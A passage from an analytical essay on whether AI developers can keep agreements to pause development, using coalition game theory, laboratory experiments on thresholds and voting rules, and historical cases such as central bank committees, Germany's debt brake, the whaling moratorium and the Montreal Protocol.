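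Suppose each of ten developers loses 6 by pausing, and every pause gives all ten a benefit of 2.5. None would pause alone, but if all ten paused, each would gain 25 − 6 = 19. Now suppose some of them form a coalition that pauses only if this makes its members better off. A coalition of two doesn't pause, because each member would get 5 and lose 6. A coalition of three does pause, because each member gets 7.5, a net gain of 1.5.

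A coalition of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop pausing, and the member that left would lose its net gain of 1.5. But in a coalition of four, a member can leave knowing that the other three will continue. It saves 6 and loses only 2.5. So the coalition shrinks to three, and the seven outsiders each get 7.5 without pausing.

If each pause is worth only 0.7 to each developer, a coalition needs at least nine members before they gain from pausing. A coalition of nine is stable because if any member left, the other eight would no longer gain from pausing and would stop. The coalition has to be this large because each pause brings so little benefit, and even if all ten developers paused, each would now gain only 1.

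An agreement can grow beyond this size if its members agree not to pause until enough others have joined. With benefits of 2.5, the three members could promise to pause only if all ten developers do. An outsider would then have to choose between a gain of 19 and nothing. But if only nine joined, they would each gain 16.5 by pausing anyway. The promise to wait is therefore itself time-inconsistent, and the tenth developer, knowing this, stays out.

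### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can promise on its own to pause if its rivals pause. In the repeated game, an unconditional promise could leave it with 0 while the other developer races. Suppose that without an agreement the developers would race, which is worth 1 to each. A developer that joins an agreement it cannot leave gets 3 if the other pauses and 0 otherwise, so it would join only if it thought the other was at least one-third likely to comply. If it can respond to a breach immediately, it gets at least 1, so joining is never worse than staying out.

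If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can race indefinitely without breaking their word. To pause, they need a common starting date or an outside body that confirms both are ready.

An escape clause, by contrast, suspends a promise already in force if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. This makes committing less risky for each developer, but one defection can free all the others from their promises. Suppose ten developers have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one defects is about 40%. If the clauses applied only after three defections, the chance of triggering them would be about 1%. But then the first two defectors would go unpunished, so the agreement would need another way to deter them.

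One compromise is to make the response proportionate. If a rival releases a model with a weaker safeguard, the others could relax that safeguard alone, and restore it when the rival does. A clause that ends the whole agreement deters defection more strongly, but it also gives a better excuse to a member that wants to leave. As with escape clauses based on new evidence, someone other than the developer should decide whether the condition has been met.

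A conditional promise also deters a rival only if the developer would actually resume development. In Gan's model it would, because a joint race is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6, assuming a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. If the chance were 60%, a joint race would be worth only 0.4, and a country would rather wait. A rival that knew this could advance without fear of a response. The threat to resume is therefore less convincing when the developer is more afraid of a joint race.

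### When a legal floor helps

A law can change what happens when developers disagree, because leaving the agreement no longer frees them to race. In the repeated game, an expected fine of more than 2 for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other developer does. As with a single developer's contract, the expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it were high enough, the agreement would hold even if the developers were impatient and didn't retaliate.

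A law that requires too little can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies in a supply chain. One creates a general-purpose model and invests in its safety. The other adapts the model for a particular use and can add more safety. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own investment, which costs the square of the safety it adds.

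The following table uses their numerical examples and assumes that the companies share revenue equally. A floor on the adapter applies to the final product.

| Legal floor | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 on the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 on the creator, 1 on the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

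If the law sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the adapter alone, the creator can stop investing in safety, knowing that the adapter will have to make up the difference and can still earn a small profit. Final safety is then lower than it would be without any law. This happens only if the floor is slightly below the unregulated level, since a higher floor would raise safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

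With suitable floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each wants the other to invest more, but neither can rely on a promise, because the adapter moves last and would cut its investment. The law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues say this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The two companies in this model are partners rather than rivals, so the result doesn't directly apply to competing developers. A weak floor can still hurt an agreement between rivals, but for a different reason. Suppose the law bans only the most reckless development, so that a joint race becomes less damaging and is worth 2 to each developer instead of 1, while a lone racer still gets 5. The threat of a joint race is then a weaker deterrent, and the discount factor needed to sustain the pause rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Developers with a discount factor of 0.6 would abandon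 an agreement they would have kept without the law. The legislature could avoid this by also penalizing the lone racer. Reducing the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 4 would lower the required discount factor back to 1/2.

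## Laboratory experiments on voting, delay and thresholds

The models of competition between developers assume that each developer works out what serves it best and expects the others to do the same. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them based on the outcome of a game. The players are usually students, and the stakes are a few euros or dollars. An experiment can therefore show that an incentive matters, but not how much it would matter to a company with billions at stake.

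### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten to play a game about avoiding a catastrophe. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and each chip contributed paid all ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount themselves, but neither was binding.

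In one version, everybody knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, players knew only a range, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

| Possible threshold | Total that guarantees safety | Average group total | Groups that guaranteed their safety | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
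| 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | None | 18% |

Groups behaved very differently when the range of possible thresholds was 20 chips rather than 10. With a threshold between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that contributed less than 155 still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping the catastrophe. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group reached 140, so none had any chance of escaping it.

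Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a change at a range of 15.8. If the range is R chips wide and the group's total is inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the player who contributes it. An expensive chip costs that player €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. With a range of 10, the chip is worth €1.50, so the player gains by contributing it. With a range of 20, it is worth €0.75, so the player loses by contributing it even though each of the other nine players would gain €0.75. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. In the widest range, each player would end up with €10 if everyone contributed every chip, and would lose €4 if nobody contributed.

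Pledges stayed high even when contributions fell. Players who knew the threshold pledged 14.7 chips on average and contributed 15.1, while those facing the widest range of possible thresholds pledged 15.8 and contributed 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, players in the two versions with the least uncertainty about the threshold said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would do, while players in the other versions said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. If AI developers behave similarly, ambitious public promises are poor evidence of future restraint when nobody knows where the danger begins.

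Better information prevented the catastrophe only once it was precise enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the average group total by half, but every group still suffered the catastrophe. More precise capability tests might likewise make developers somewhat more careful, but not careful enough. The extra care would still be useful where harm increases gradually. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

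The effect of uncertainty on cooperation depends on what people are uncertain about. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that cooperation survived uncertainty about how much damage crossing the threshold would do. (The later paper reuses the earlier results for the known threshold and the widest range, so the two are not independent.) For AI developers, this suggests that agreeing on where a dangerous capability begins may help cooperation more than agreeing on how bad the consequences would be.

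The predicted dividing line is the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of an additional expensive chip, so the change between 10 and 20 chips does not translate into a margin of error for AI tests. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the widest range should support cooperation. A developer might lose far more than that in a catastrophe, but holding back might also cost it billions. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether people respond to this ratio or find it harder to agree when the range is wide.

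A developer can promise to stay below an exact test score even if nobody knows the score at which the danger begins. The exact number makes a breach easier to see, but going slightly over it adds only slightly to the risk, so fear of the catastrophe won't keep developers below it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty is large, the parties need to set penalties themselves, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A fine for exceeding the stated score would restore the sharp penalty that developers would face if the danger point were known.

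Errors in capability tests add to the uncertainty. Everyone in the experiment could count the chips, but a developer may not know exactly how capable its own model is. If danger begins somewhere between 145 and 155 on some scale and a test can be wrong by 5 in either direction, the model's distance from the danger point could fall anywhere in a range 20 units wide, rather than 10.

The students played for real only once, after five practice rounds in changing groups, so they could not punish a free rider later. Developers can punish one later, which might make cooperation easier. But developers also have a prize to win by racing ahead alone, an incentive the experiment lacked.

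### Choosing a voting rule in advance

Developers or directors who set up a body with binding votes have to choose how many votes a change will need. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, tested how well people make this choice before they know their own interests. In Nuremberg, 130 participants voted in groups of five on whether to adopt a change. Each participant first saw 21 lists of possible gains and losses from a change, with their probabilities, and chose for each list how many votes the change should need. Later, the participants learned their own gains or losses for three of the lists and voted. The computer applied the voting rule chosen by one randomly selected group member.

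In one case, each of five people had a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 from the change and a one-third chance of losing €5. The best rule requires four votes to approve it. If two people lose, they lose a total of €10 while the other three gain €6, so three votes should not be enough. If only one person loses, the other four gain €8, so the change is worth making.

Participants adjusted their voting rules in the right direction, but not far enough. When the best rule required one more vote, participants required only about 0.43 more on average. When unanimity was best, 48% chose it, and nearly a fifth chose a rule that let one or two people impose the change on everyone else. One of the 130 participants chose the best rule in all 21 cases.

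If everyone had voted selfishly, these mistakes in choosing rules would have cost groups more than a third of the possible gains. The results would have been worst where unanimity was the best rule. There, a group could gain €0.53 on average with the right rule, but would have lost €0.94 under the rules people chose, which is worse than if the change had been forbidden altogether.

It is less clear that people avoid extreme rules as such. Engelmann and colleagues state that 73% of participants never chose either a one-vote rule or unanimity. That would mean at most 27% ever chose unanimity, which can't be right if 48% of choices were for unanimity in the cases where it was best.

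Participants also paid too much attention to how likely a loss was. When each person would either gain or lose €2.50, a simple majority is best whatever the odds, because the vote shows how many people would lose. But participants required 2.4 votes on average when the chance of losing was one third, 3.0 when it was one half, and 3.7 when it was two thirds. The founders of a safety board could make the same mistake by setting a low voting requirement for releases that will probably harm nobody but might harm a few members severely.

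This experiment is only loosely comparable to a safety board, because everyone at risk in it had a vote, whereas much of the harm from an AI model could fall on the public, who would have no vote. The participants also had no reason to fear that they would be tempted later, so the experiment could not test Dal Bó's prediction that people who expect to be tempted will choose a supermajority rule. Directors with expert advice and months to think might make fewer mistakes than students with an hour, but they might also be less impartial.

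### Bargaining over a standing default

In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) had 96 students at the University of California San Diego divide 60 tokens, worth $2, in committees of three. In each round, every member wrote a proposal and the computer put one of the three to a vote. A new division needed the support of one particular member, the veto player, and at least one other. The division in force at the end of each round became the default for the next. The game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round in half of the sessions and a 50% chance in the others, to imitate different discount factors.

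In the equilibrium that Nunnari tests, the veto player ends up with nearly everything, because he can block any change that hurts him and needs only one ally to pass his own proposals. The students in the experiment behaved similarly. In the more patient committees, a veto player's successful proposal took an average of 17 tokens from the richer of the other two members, with 9 going to the poorer member and 8 to the veto player. The veto player's share kept rising over the rounds, though more slowly in these committees.

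The veto preserved some kinds of default very well and others much less well. The table shows how often each kind remained in place, at least roughly, after another round.

| Default | 75% chance of another round | 50% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| The veto player has at least two thirds | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 80% | 55% |
| The other two share most of the tokens | 67% | 29% |

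A veto therefore protects a strict threshold only if its holder wants to keep that threshold. If the chair holds the veto and prefers a looser threshold, the board may move gradually toward the chair's preference. Theory predicted that the last two kinds of default would collapse immediately, so ordinary defaults lasted longer than expected. Even so, a default with an 80% chance of surviving each round has only about a one-in-three chance of surviving five rounds.

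Nunnari's students did little to protect one another. In Diermeier and Fong's model, a member defends a colleague's share because the proposer could win over a colleague with nothing left by offering very little. But in Nunnari's patient committees, members' votes on the veto player's proposals did not depend on how much their colleague would get. In the impatient committees, members were less likely to support a proposal that gave their colleague more. The experiment does not test the model exactly, because Diermeier and Fong assume one permanent proposer, while Nunnari's members took turns proposing at random.

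In Nunnari's theory, barring the veto player from making proposals should keep his share from drifting, at least in equilibria that meet two technical conditions. A safety board could apply this by giving one member a veto over loosening the threshold and letting only the others make proposals. The experiment did not include such a committee, so this remains a theoretical prediction.

Vetoes also slow committees down. *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games* describes experiments in which committees divided a sum of money once, and the sum shrank after every failed proposal. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree, and the veto players' proposals attracted less support than other members'. On a safety board, a veto would delay changes that correct the rules as well as changes that loosen them.

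Real directors can talk to one another before they vote. *Durable coalitions and communication* (Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, 2017) studied committees with an endogenous default, comparing those whose members could exchange messages freely before each proposal, either publicly or privately, with those that had no communication. According to Nunnari's later paper, communication changed which divisions people treated as fair. He also cites experiments in which it helped members sustain strategies that depend on past behaviour, such as punishing someone who broke a promise. Results from committees that can't communicate may therefore understate how well a board can hold its members to an agreement, though directors could also use private conversations to form a majority against a strict colleague.

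All these committees were dividing money, so every token one member gained came from another member. Directors who set a safety threshold, by contrast, can all benefit from outsiders' trust or all lose it. Nunnari suggests next studying policies on a single scale and decisions that include a shared benefit.

### Planning on behalf of a group

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) comes closer to the problem of broken plans. Participants acted as "social planners" who chose a common stream of payoffs for people who discount the future. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, meaning that they gave extra weight to immediate payoffs. Such a planner may choose the later of two payoffs when both are far away, then switch to the earlier one when it becomes available. Fewer than 2% of planners were time-consistent, so nearly all of the remaining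 quarter were inconsistent in some other way.

The planners could have been inconsistent in this way without lacking self-control. Roughly a third acted as if they were simply adding up everyone's payoffs, which produces present bias when members differ in patience, as in the example of Constantine and Patience. The other planners also seemed to care about how the payoffs were distributed. Each planner decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether a vote would have reduced or increased the inconsistency.

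### A promise that everyone wants to break

None of these experiments tests Riboni's claim that a committee can keep a promise even if all its members are tempted to break it. Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced temptation but had no vote. In Nunnari's experiment, the default depended on the committee's earlier decisions, but no outsiders decided whether to trust the committee.

An experiment could test Riboni's mechanism using the earlier trust example, with two participants as the board and others as the outsiders. In some pairs, the board members would gain unequally from a loosening, 6 and 2 as in the example. In other pairs, both would gain 2 or both would gain 6. If the mechanism works, the unequal pairs should keep the strict threshold more often than the equal pairs. This difference should disappear if the strict threshold returns automatically after every round.

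If the mixed pairs did no better, the case for a diverse board would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if all the pairs kept their promise, because they may just dislike breaking promises, as in Konrad and Huck's model. The experimenter would have to separate that dislike from the effect of the default, perhaps by running the same game without calling anything a promise.

These experiments also don't show how far ahead committee members look when a chair can keep making proposals. In the earlier example with four safety packages, a chair with three rounds and a known end gets his favourite even if members look only one vote ahead, because a majority supports each step towards it. With no fixed end, far-sighted members stop him after the first step, but short-sighted members would let him continue. Open-ended discussion therefore gives the protection that theory predicts only if directors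 think at least two votes ahead.

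## The record of central banks, debt rules and treaties

Central bankers and governments have voted for decades on interest rates, public debt and whole industries, sometimes under rules much like those in the models. But countries chose these rules rather than being assigned them at random, so a country with a strict rule might have behaved well without it.

| Institution | Who proposes | Default | Votes needed to change it | Exit | Penalty |
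|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee | The chair | The current interest rate | More than half | None, since one rate applies to everyone | None |
| Germany's debt brake | The government or members of either chamber | The borrowing limit in the constitution | Two thirds in both chambers | None | The constitutional court can void a budget law |
| International Whaling Commission | Any member government | A commercial catch limit of zero | Three quarters of the votes cast | A member can object within 90 days or leave | None from the commission itself |
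| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Any member government | The agreed schedule of cuts | Two thirds, with majorities among both developing and richer countries | A member can leave on a year's notice | Suspension of treaty privileges for violators, and trade bans against outsiders |

### How interest rate committees decide

Interest rate committees provide the most data because they meet several times a year and publish their decisions. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) uses decisions from Canada, England, the euro area, Sweden and the United States to compare four models of how such a committee works. In the first, the chair dictates the rate. In the second, the median member decides. In the third, taken from Romer and Rosenthal, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In the fourth, the consensus model, any change needs a supermajority.

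The consensus procedure in *Making Monetary Policy by Committee* (Ruge-Murcia, 2010) resembles the step-by-step voting on the nine-member safety board. Committee members first decide by simple majority whether to raise or lower the interest rate. They then vote on one small step at a time and stop when a step fails to win a supermajority.

To see how the accounts differ, suppose seven members have ideal rates of 2%, 2.25%, 2.5% and so on up to 3.5%. The chair wants 3.5%, and the consensus procedure requires five votes.

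| Procedure | Result from a rate of 2.25% | From 2.6% | From 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair dictates | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| The median member decides | 2.75% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| The chair makes one offer | 3.25% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Consensus | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3% |

If the chair makes a single offer, the committee may move policy past the median member's ideal point. Under consensus, the committee stops short of that point or leaves policy unchanged.

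Nobody can observe the members' ideal rates directly, so Riboni and Ruge-Murcia assume that all members respond to inflation and output in the same way, except that some always want a higher rate than others. They estimate each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual decisions most probable. The consensus model fits best for all five banks, even though the committees in England, Sweden and the United States formally decide by simple majority.

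Ruge-Murcia also compares the consensus model with one in which a single banker sets her ideal rate at every meeting. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Central bank | Decisions with no change | No change, consensus model | Typical error, consensus model | Typical error, single banker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 42% | 54% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
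| England | 73% | 75% | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| Euro area | 83% | 87% | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Sweden | 68% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| United States | 51% | 61% | 0.75 | 1.54 |

The single-banker model is easy to outperform. It assumes that the banker's ideal rate moves a little with every new figure, so it predicts that she will never leave the rate unchanged. Real individuals often leave it unchanged, perhaps because they are uncertain or dislike frequent small changes. The comparison with the other committee procedures is more informative because it tests what a committee does once it decides to change the rate.

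Other studies have similar findings. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, examined more than 20 years of decisions in England, the United States and the euro area, and found similar consensus-building whether or not the committee formally publishes individual votes. *How do central banks make decisions?* (Ruge-Murcia, 2022) finds that the Bank of Canada's decisions fit a consensus outcome better than the median member's preferences.

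A safety board may therefore operate under a different voting rule from the one in its charter. If the charter requires three votes out of five, the board might in practice wait for four. That custom would protect a safety threshold while the custom lasted, but a chair who wanted a faster decision could drop the custom without amending the charter.

### A governor who became a chair

Israel offers a cleaner comparison because the same bank changed its procedure. Until 2010, the governor of the Bank of Israel set interest rates alone, with an advisory committee whose members he appointed and whose advice he could ignore. A new law gave the decision to a committee of six: the governor, two other members of the bank's staff and three outsiders. They decide by majority vote, and the governor breaks ties.

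Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2016), in *Collective versus Individual Decisionmaking*, analysed 257 decisions from 1995 to 2015. Stanley Fischer was governor both when the governor decided alone and when the governor had one vote among several, so they could also compare his decisions under the two arrangements.

| | Sole governor | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that left the rate unchanged | 40% | 72% |
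| Fischer's decisions that left the rate unchanged | 44% | 62% |
| Standard deviation of rate changes, all decisions | 0.47 points | 0.14 points |

The difference in Fischer's record is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The financial crisis may also explain it, because it struck while he was deciding alone and called for large cuts. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni therefore simulated how a single governor would have responded to the inflation and unemployment that the committee faced. In the simulation, the governor changed the rate more often and by larger amounts than the committee did. A simulated committee facing the earlier conditions changed it less often than the governors had.

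These simulations only partly solve the problem, because they rely on the same models whose realism is in question. The dates are also imprecise. The committee made its first decision in October 2011, but Ruge-Murcia and Riboni count the 16 decisions before that as collective, since the published minutes already showed managers giving the governor individual recommendations. The committee was still more than a formality, since at least one member dissented in 16 of its first 51 meetings and the governor once needed his tie-breaking vote.

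The Israeli evidence supports the claim that committees keep a default in place longer than individuals do, but it doesn't show that they keep it for good reasons. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni leave open whether the extra inertia made Israelis better off.

### Proposals designed to pass

At the Federal Reserve, the committee always adopts the chair's proposal. Members dissent in about a third of meetings, but never enough of them to block it. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) argues that the chair designs proposals that will pass, rather than deciding alone and having the others go along.

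In Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's model, the chair proposes an interest rate. If the committee rejects it, the median member may get to make a counter-proposal, so a chair who expects this will start with a rate she would accept. The possibility of a counter-proposal can therefore restrain the chair even if the record never shows one. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia estimated the model on 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008, using the economic figures available to members at the time.

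The rival model assumes a dictator who changes the rate only when it is more than a quarter of a point from his ideal. He would leave the rate unchanged in less than 7% of meetings, while the real committee did so in about 53%. He would also reverse direction from one meeting to the next in close to 60% of cases, compared with 3% for the committee. The shared-power model fits better over the whole period and under each of the five chairs, including Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan, who had reputations for dominance.

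The one-vote theory also predicts that an extreme default lets the chair pull the outcome further towards his own ideal. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia allowed for this effect in their estimates and found no sign of it. Fed chairs seem unable or unwilling to exploit a bad default, perhaps because they will need the same colleagues' support at the next meeting six weeks later. A developer's chair who wants one particular release may care less about keeping that support.

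It is still unclear how much power the chair has. Romer and Romer, who read the transcripts, concluded that chairs could generally impose their views. Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011), in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*, show that overconfident members and a chair with agenda-setting rights can together explain why committees disagree and the chair almost never loses. *The Role of the Chairman* gives a simpler reason for caution, that a defeat could damage the credibility of both the chair and the committee. A model with a restrained chair and a model of a committee of equals with an unwritten supermajority rule predict the same interest rates, so the Fed's decisions fit both equally well.

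More seriously for the question of commitment, these estimated models assume that members look ahead only within a meeting and ignore that today's rate will be the default at the next one. The member in the trust example held firm because of that effect on the next meeting. The studies show that committees resist change and restrain their chairs, but not that a committee can resist a temptation all its members share.

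### Independence and inflation

Governments have mostly dealt with the temptation to go back on their commitments by giving the decision to someone else. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* describes five decades of reforms that generally made central banks more independent of governments. Inflation fell in most countries over much of the same period. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation on average.

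Neither pattern proves that independence lowered inflation. A public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Cheaper imports and tighter budgets may also have lowered inflation around the time of the reforms.

It is also hard to say when a central bank became independent. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni report the economist Alex Cukierman's scores for the Bank of Israel's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for independence under the old law stayed at 0.46, while the score for independence in practice rose from 0.13 before 1985 to 0.64 in 2003, years before parliament passed the new law. A researcher who dated the reform by the new law would therefore look for its effects too late.

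Recent inflation has been a harsher test of central bank independence. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed a central bank governor in March 2021, two days after a large increase in interest rates. The bank cut rates from 19% to 14% later that year while inflation was rising, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. The European Central Bank, whose independence governments can hardly weaken without amending a treaty, also let euro area inflation exceed 10% that month. But it raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4% in little more than a year, although this made borrowing more expensive for heavily indebted member states.

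Two cases can't settle the matter, and Turkey had other economic problems. But the cases suggest looking at who can dismiss the decision maker as well as at the legal provisions on autonomy.

### Germany's debt brake

Whether a supermajority rule holds also depends on who is voting when a change is proposed. Germany wrote its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit without the effects of booms and recessions) to 0.35% of national income. An amendment needs two thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

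An escape clause always offered an easier way around Germany's debt limit. It allows a majority of the Bundestag's members to suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, and they did so during the pandemic and again during the energy crisis. The government then tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the constitutional court blocked the transfer in November 2023. Unlike a developer that judges its own tests, the German government faced an outside judge that was willing to rule against it despite serious political consequences. The dispute over the resulting budget shortfall helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

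No judge had to approve the reasons for the March 2025 amendment to the debt brake. The Christian Democrats had won the February election after promising in their manifesto to keep the brake. Nine days after the vote, their leader, Friedrich Merz, agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. Defence and related security spending above 1% of national income would no longer count towards the limit, and neither would a new €500 billion infrastructure fund. The states would also be allowed to run small deficits.

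The two parties needed the Greens, and even the three together had enough seats only in the outgoing parliament.

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens | 520 | 413 |
| Two thirds of all members | 489 | 420 |

The old parliament kept its full powers until the new one met on 25 March, so Merz and the Social Democrats had it vote on the amendment on 18 March. The constitutional court refused to stop the session, and the amendment passed by an announced 513 votes to 207. Three days later, the Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary.

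In the new parliament, the three parties would have needed votes from either the far-right AfD or the Left party. The Left wanted more borrowing but opposed the military spending, so looser debt rules might still have passed, on different terms. By choosing when to hold the vote, the parties that controlled the agenda also chose whose support they needed.

The Greens used their position to obtain €100 billion of the new fund for climate measures and a requirement that the fund pay for additional investment. The analysis of supermajority rules for deficits predicts this kind of bargaining when a government is short of votes. The outcome also fits Dal Bó's result that a supermajority rule works only if enough strict members are present. The Greens had wanted looser borrowing rules for years, so they had little reason to defend this one.

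It is harder to decide whether Germany gave in to temptation. There is a good case that the defence part of the package responded to new information, because the doubts about American protection that Merz pointed to had grown sharply in the weeks around the election. The infrastructure part lacks such a case, because his party already knew about Germany's worn-out bridges and railways when it wrote its manifesto.

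In Sweden, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so an outgoing majority cannot amend the constitution alone. A developer could similarly require its safety board to vote twice before loosening a threshold, with new directors elected between the votes. This would also delay justified corrections, so it suits the threshold itself better than the details of a test.

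### The whaling moratorium

A government that loses a vote in Berlin is still bound by German law, but members of the International Whaling Commission are sovereign states, and the commission's rules let them refuse to be bound by a vote they lose. Under its 1946 convention, changing the catch limits requires three quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Many of the countries that voted in favour did no whaling, and several had joined only in the years before the vote.

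The three-quarters rule has since protected the moratorium. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration needed only a simple majority and had no legal force. Restoring commercial catches would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, so that majority could not end the moratorium.

The three-quarters requirement also kept the moratorium in place despite new information. The 1982 decision called for a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and promised to consider new limits. The commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which members accepted in principle in 1994 but have never used to allow commercial whaling. Some governments doubted that inspectors could enforce the limits, and others opposed whaling whatever the scientists found. Many members had presented the pause as temporary,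 but it became permanent because no three-quarters majority could agree on how to end it.

Countries that wanted to hunt whales had other ways to avoid the moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected within the 90 days allowed, so the moratorium never bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Japan then continued whaling under an exception for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research.

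Japan tried to change the International Whaling Commission's rules before leaving it. In 2018, it proposed letting a simple majority set catch limits in some cases, as part of a package that would bring back commercial whaling. Members rejected the package 41 to 27. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, while ending its hunts in the Antarctic.

The theory of agreements among independent developers predicts that when a member would do well outside an agreement, the others will loosen it to keep that member in. In the whaling case, they didn't. Most of the 41 governments had no whaling of their own to give up under a strict rule, and many of their voters would have punished a compromise. They could keep their threshold intact by letting it apply to fewer of the countries that mattered. An AI body whose members mostly don't develop frontier models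 could make the same choice, and the results would be worse if even one member that left could cause a catastrophe.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries can also leave the Montreal Protocol, but its parties made staying outside expensive. The 1987 treaty controls chemicals such as CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original plan was to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

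Members of the treaty can tighten controls on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no member has a right of objection like Norway's. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

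In practice, members have made adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still have mattered, because the Fed study suggests that a vote everyone can foresee may shape a proposal without taking place. A reluctant government that expects to lose a vote has reason to settle for a longer deadline. The unanimous record doesn't show how often this happened.

The treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, unless they meet its standards anyway. In the earlier example of ten developers, the stable coalition had only three members, because leaving a larger one saved a member 3.5 on balance. A trade ban can make a larger coalition stable. If every member refuses some trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.6 for every member it can't trade with, a member that leaves a coalition of five loses 2.4 in trade. That is less than the 3.5 it saves, so it leaves.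 In a coalition of seven, it would lose 3.6, so it stays, and the remaining outsiders want to join.

The coalition can therefore settle at three members or at ten, depending on where it starts. To guard against a small start, the negotiators had the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. But the example assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade, and a threat to cut off an important supplier may not be credible.

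Richer members also pay developing countries' conversion costs through a special fund. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The effects of the trade ban and the fund are hard to separate because governments deciding whether to join faced both.

### Rules that nobody was much tempted to break

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging of these cases for AI, but the temptation to renegotiate was probably also weakest there. A few large companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. An AI developer that expects to win the market by racing would have a much stronger incentive to renegotiate.

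Similar trade measures for AI could deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing or access to large markets. They would work best against a developer that depends on foreign suppliers and customers. They would also have to start early, because model weights are easy to copy and a developer that already has the chips it needs has less to lose.

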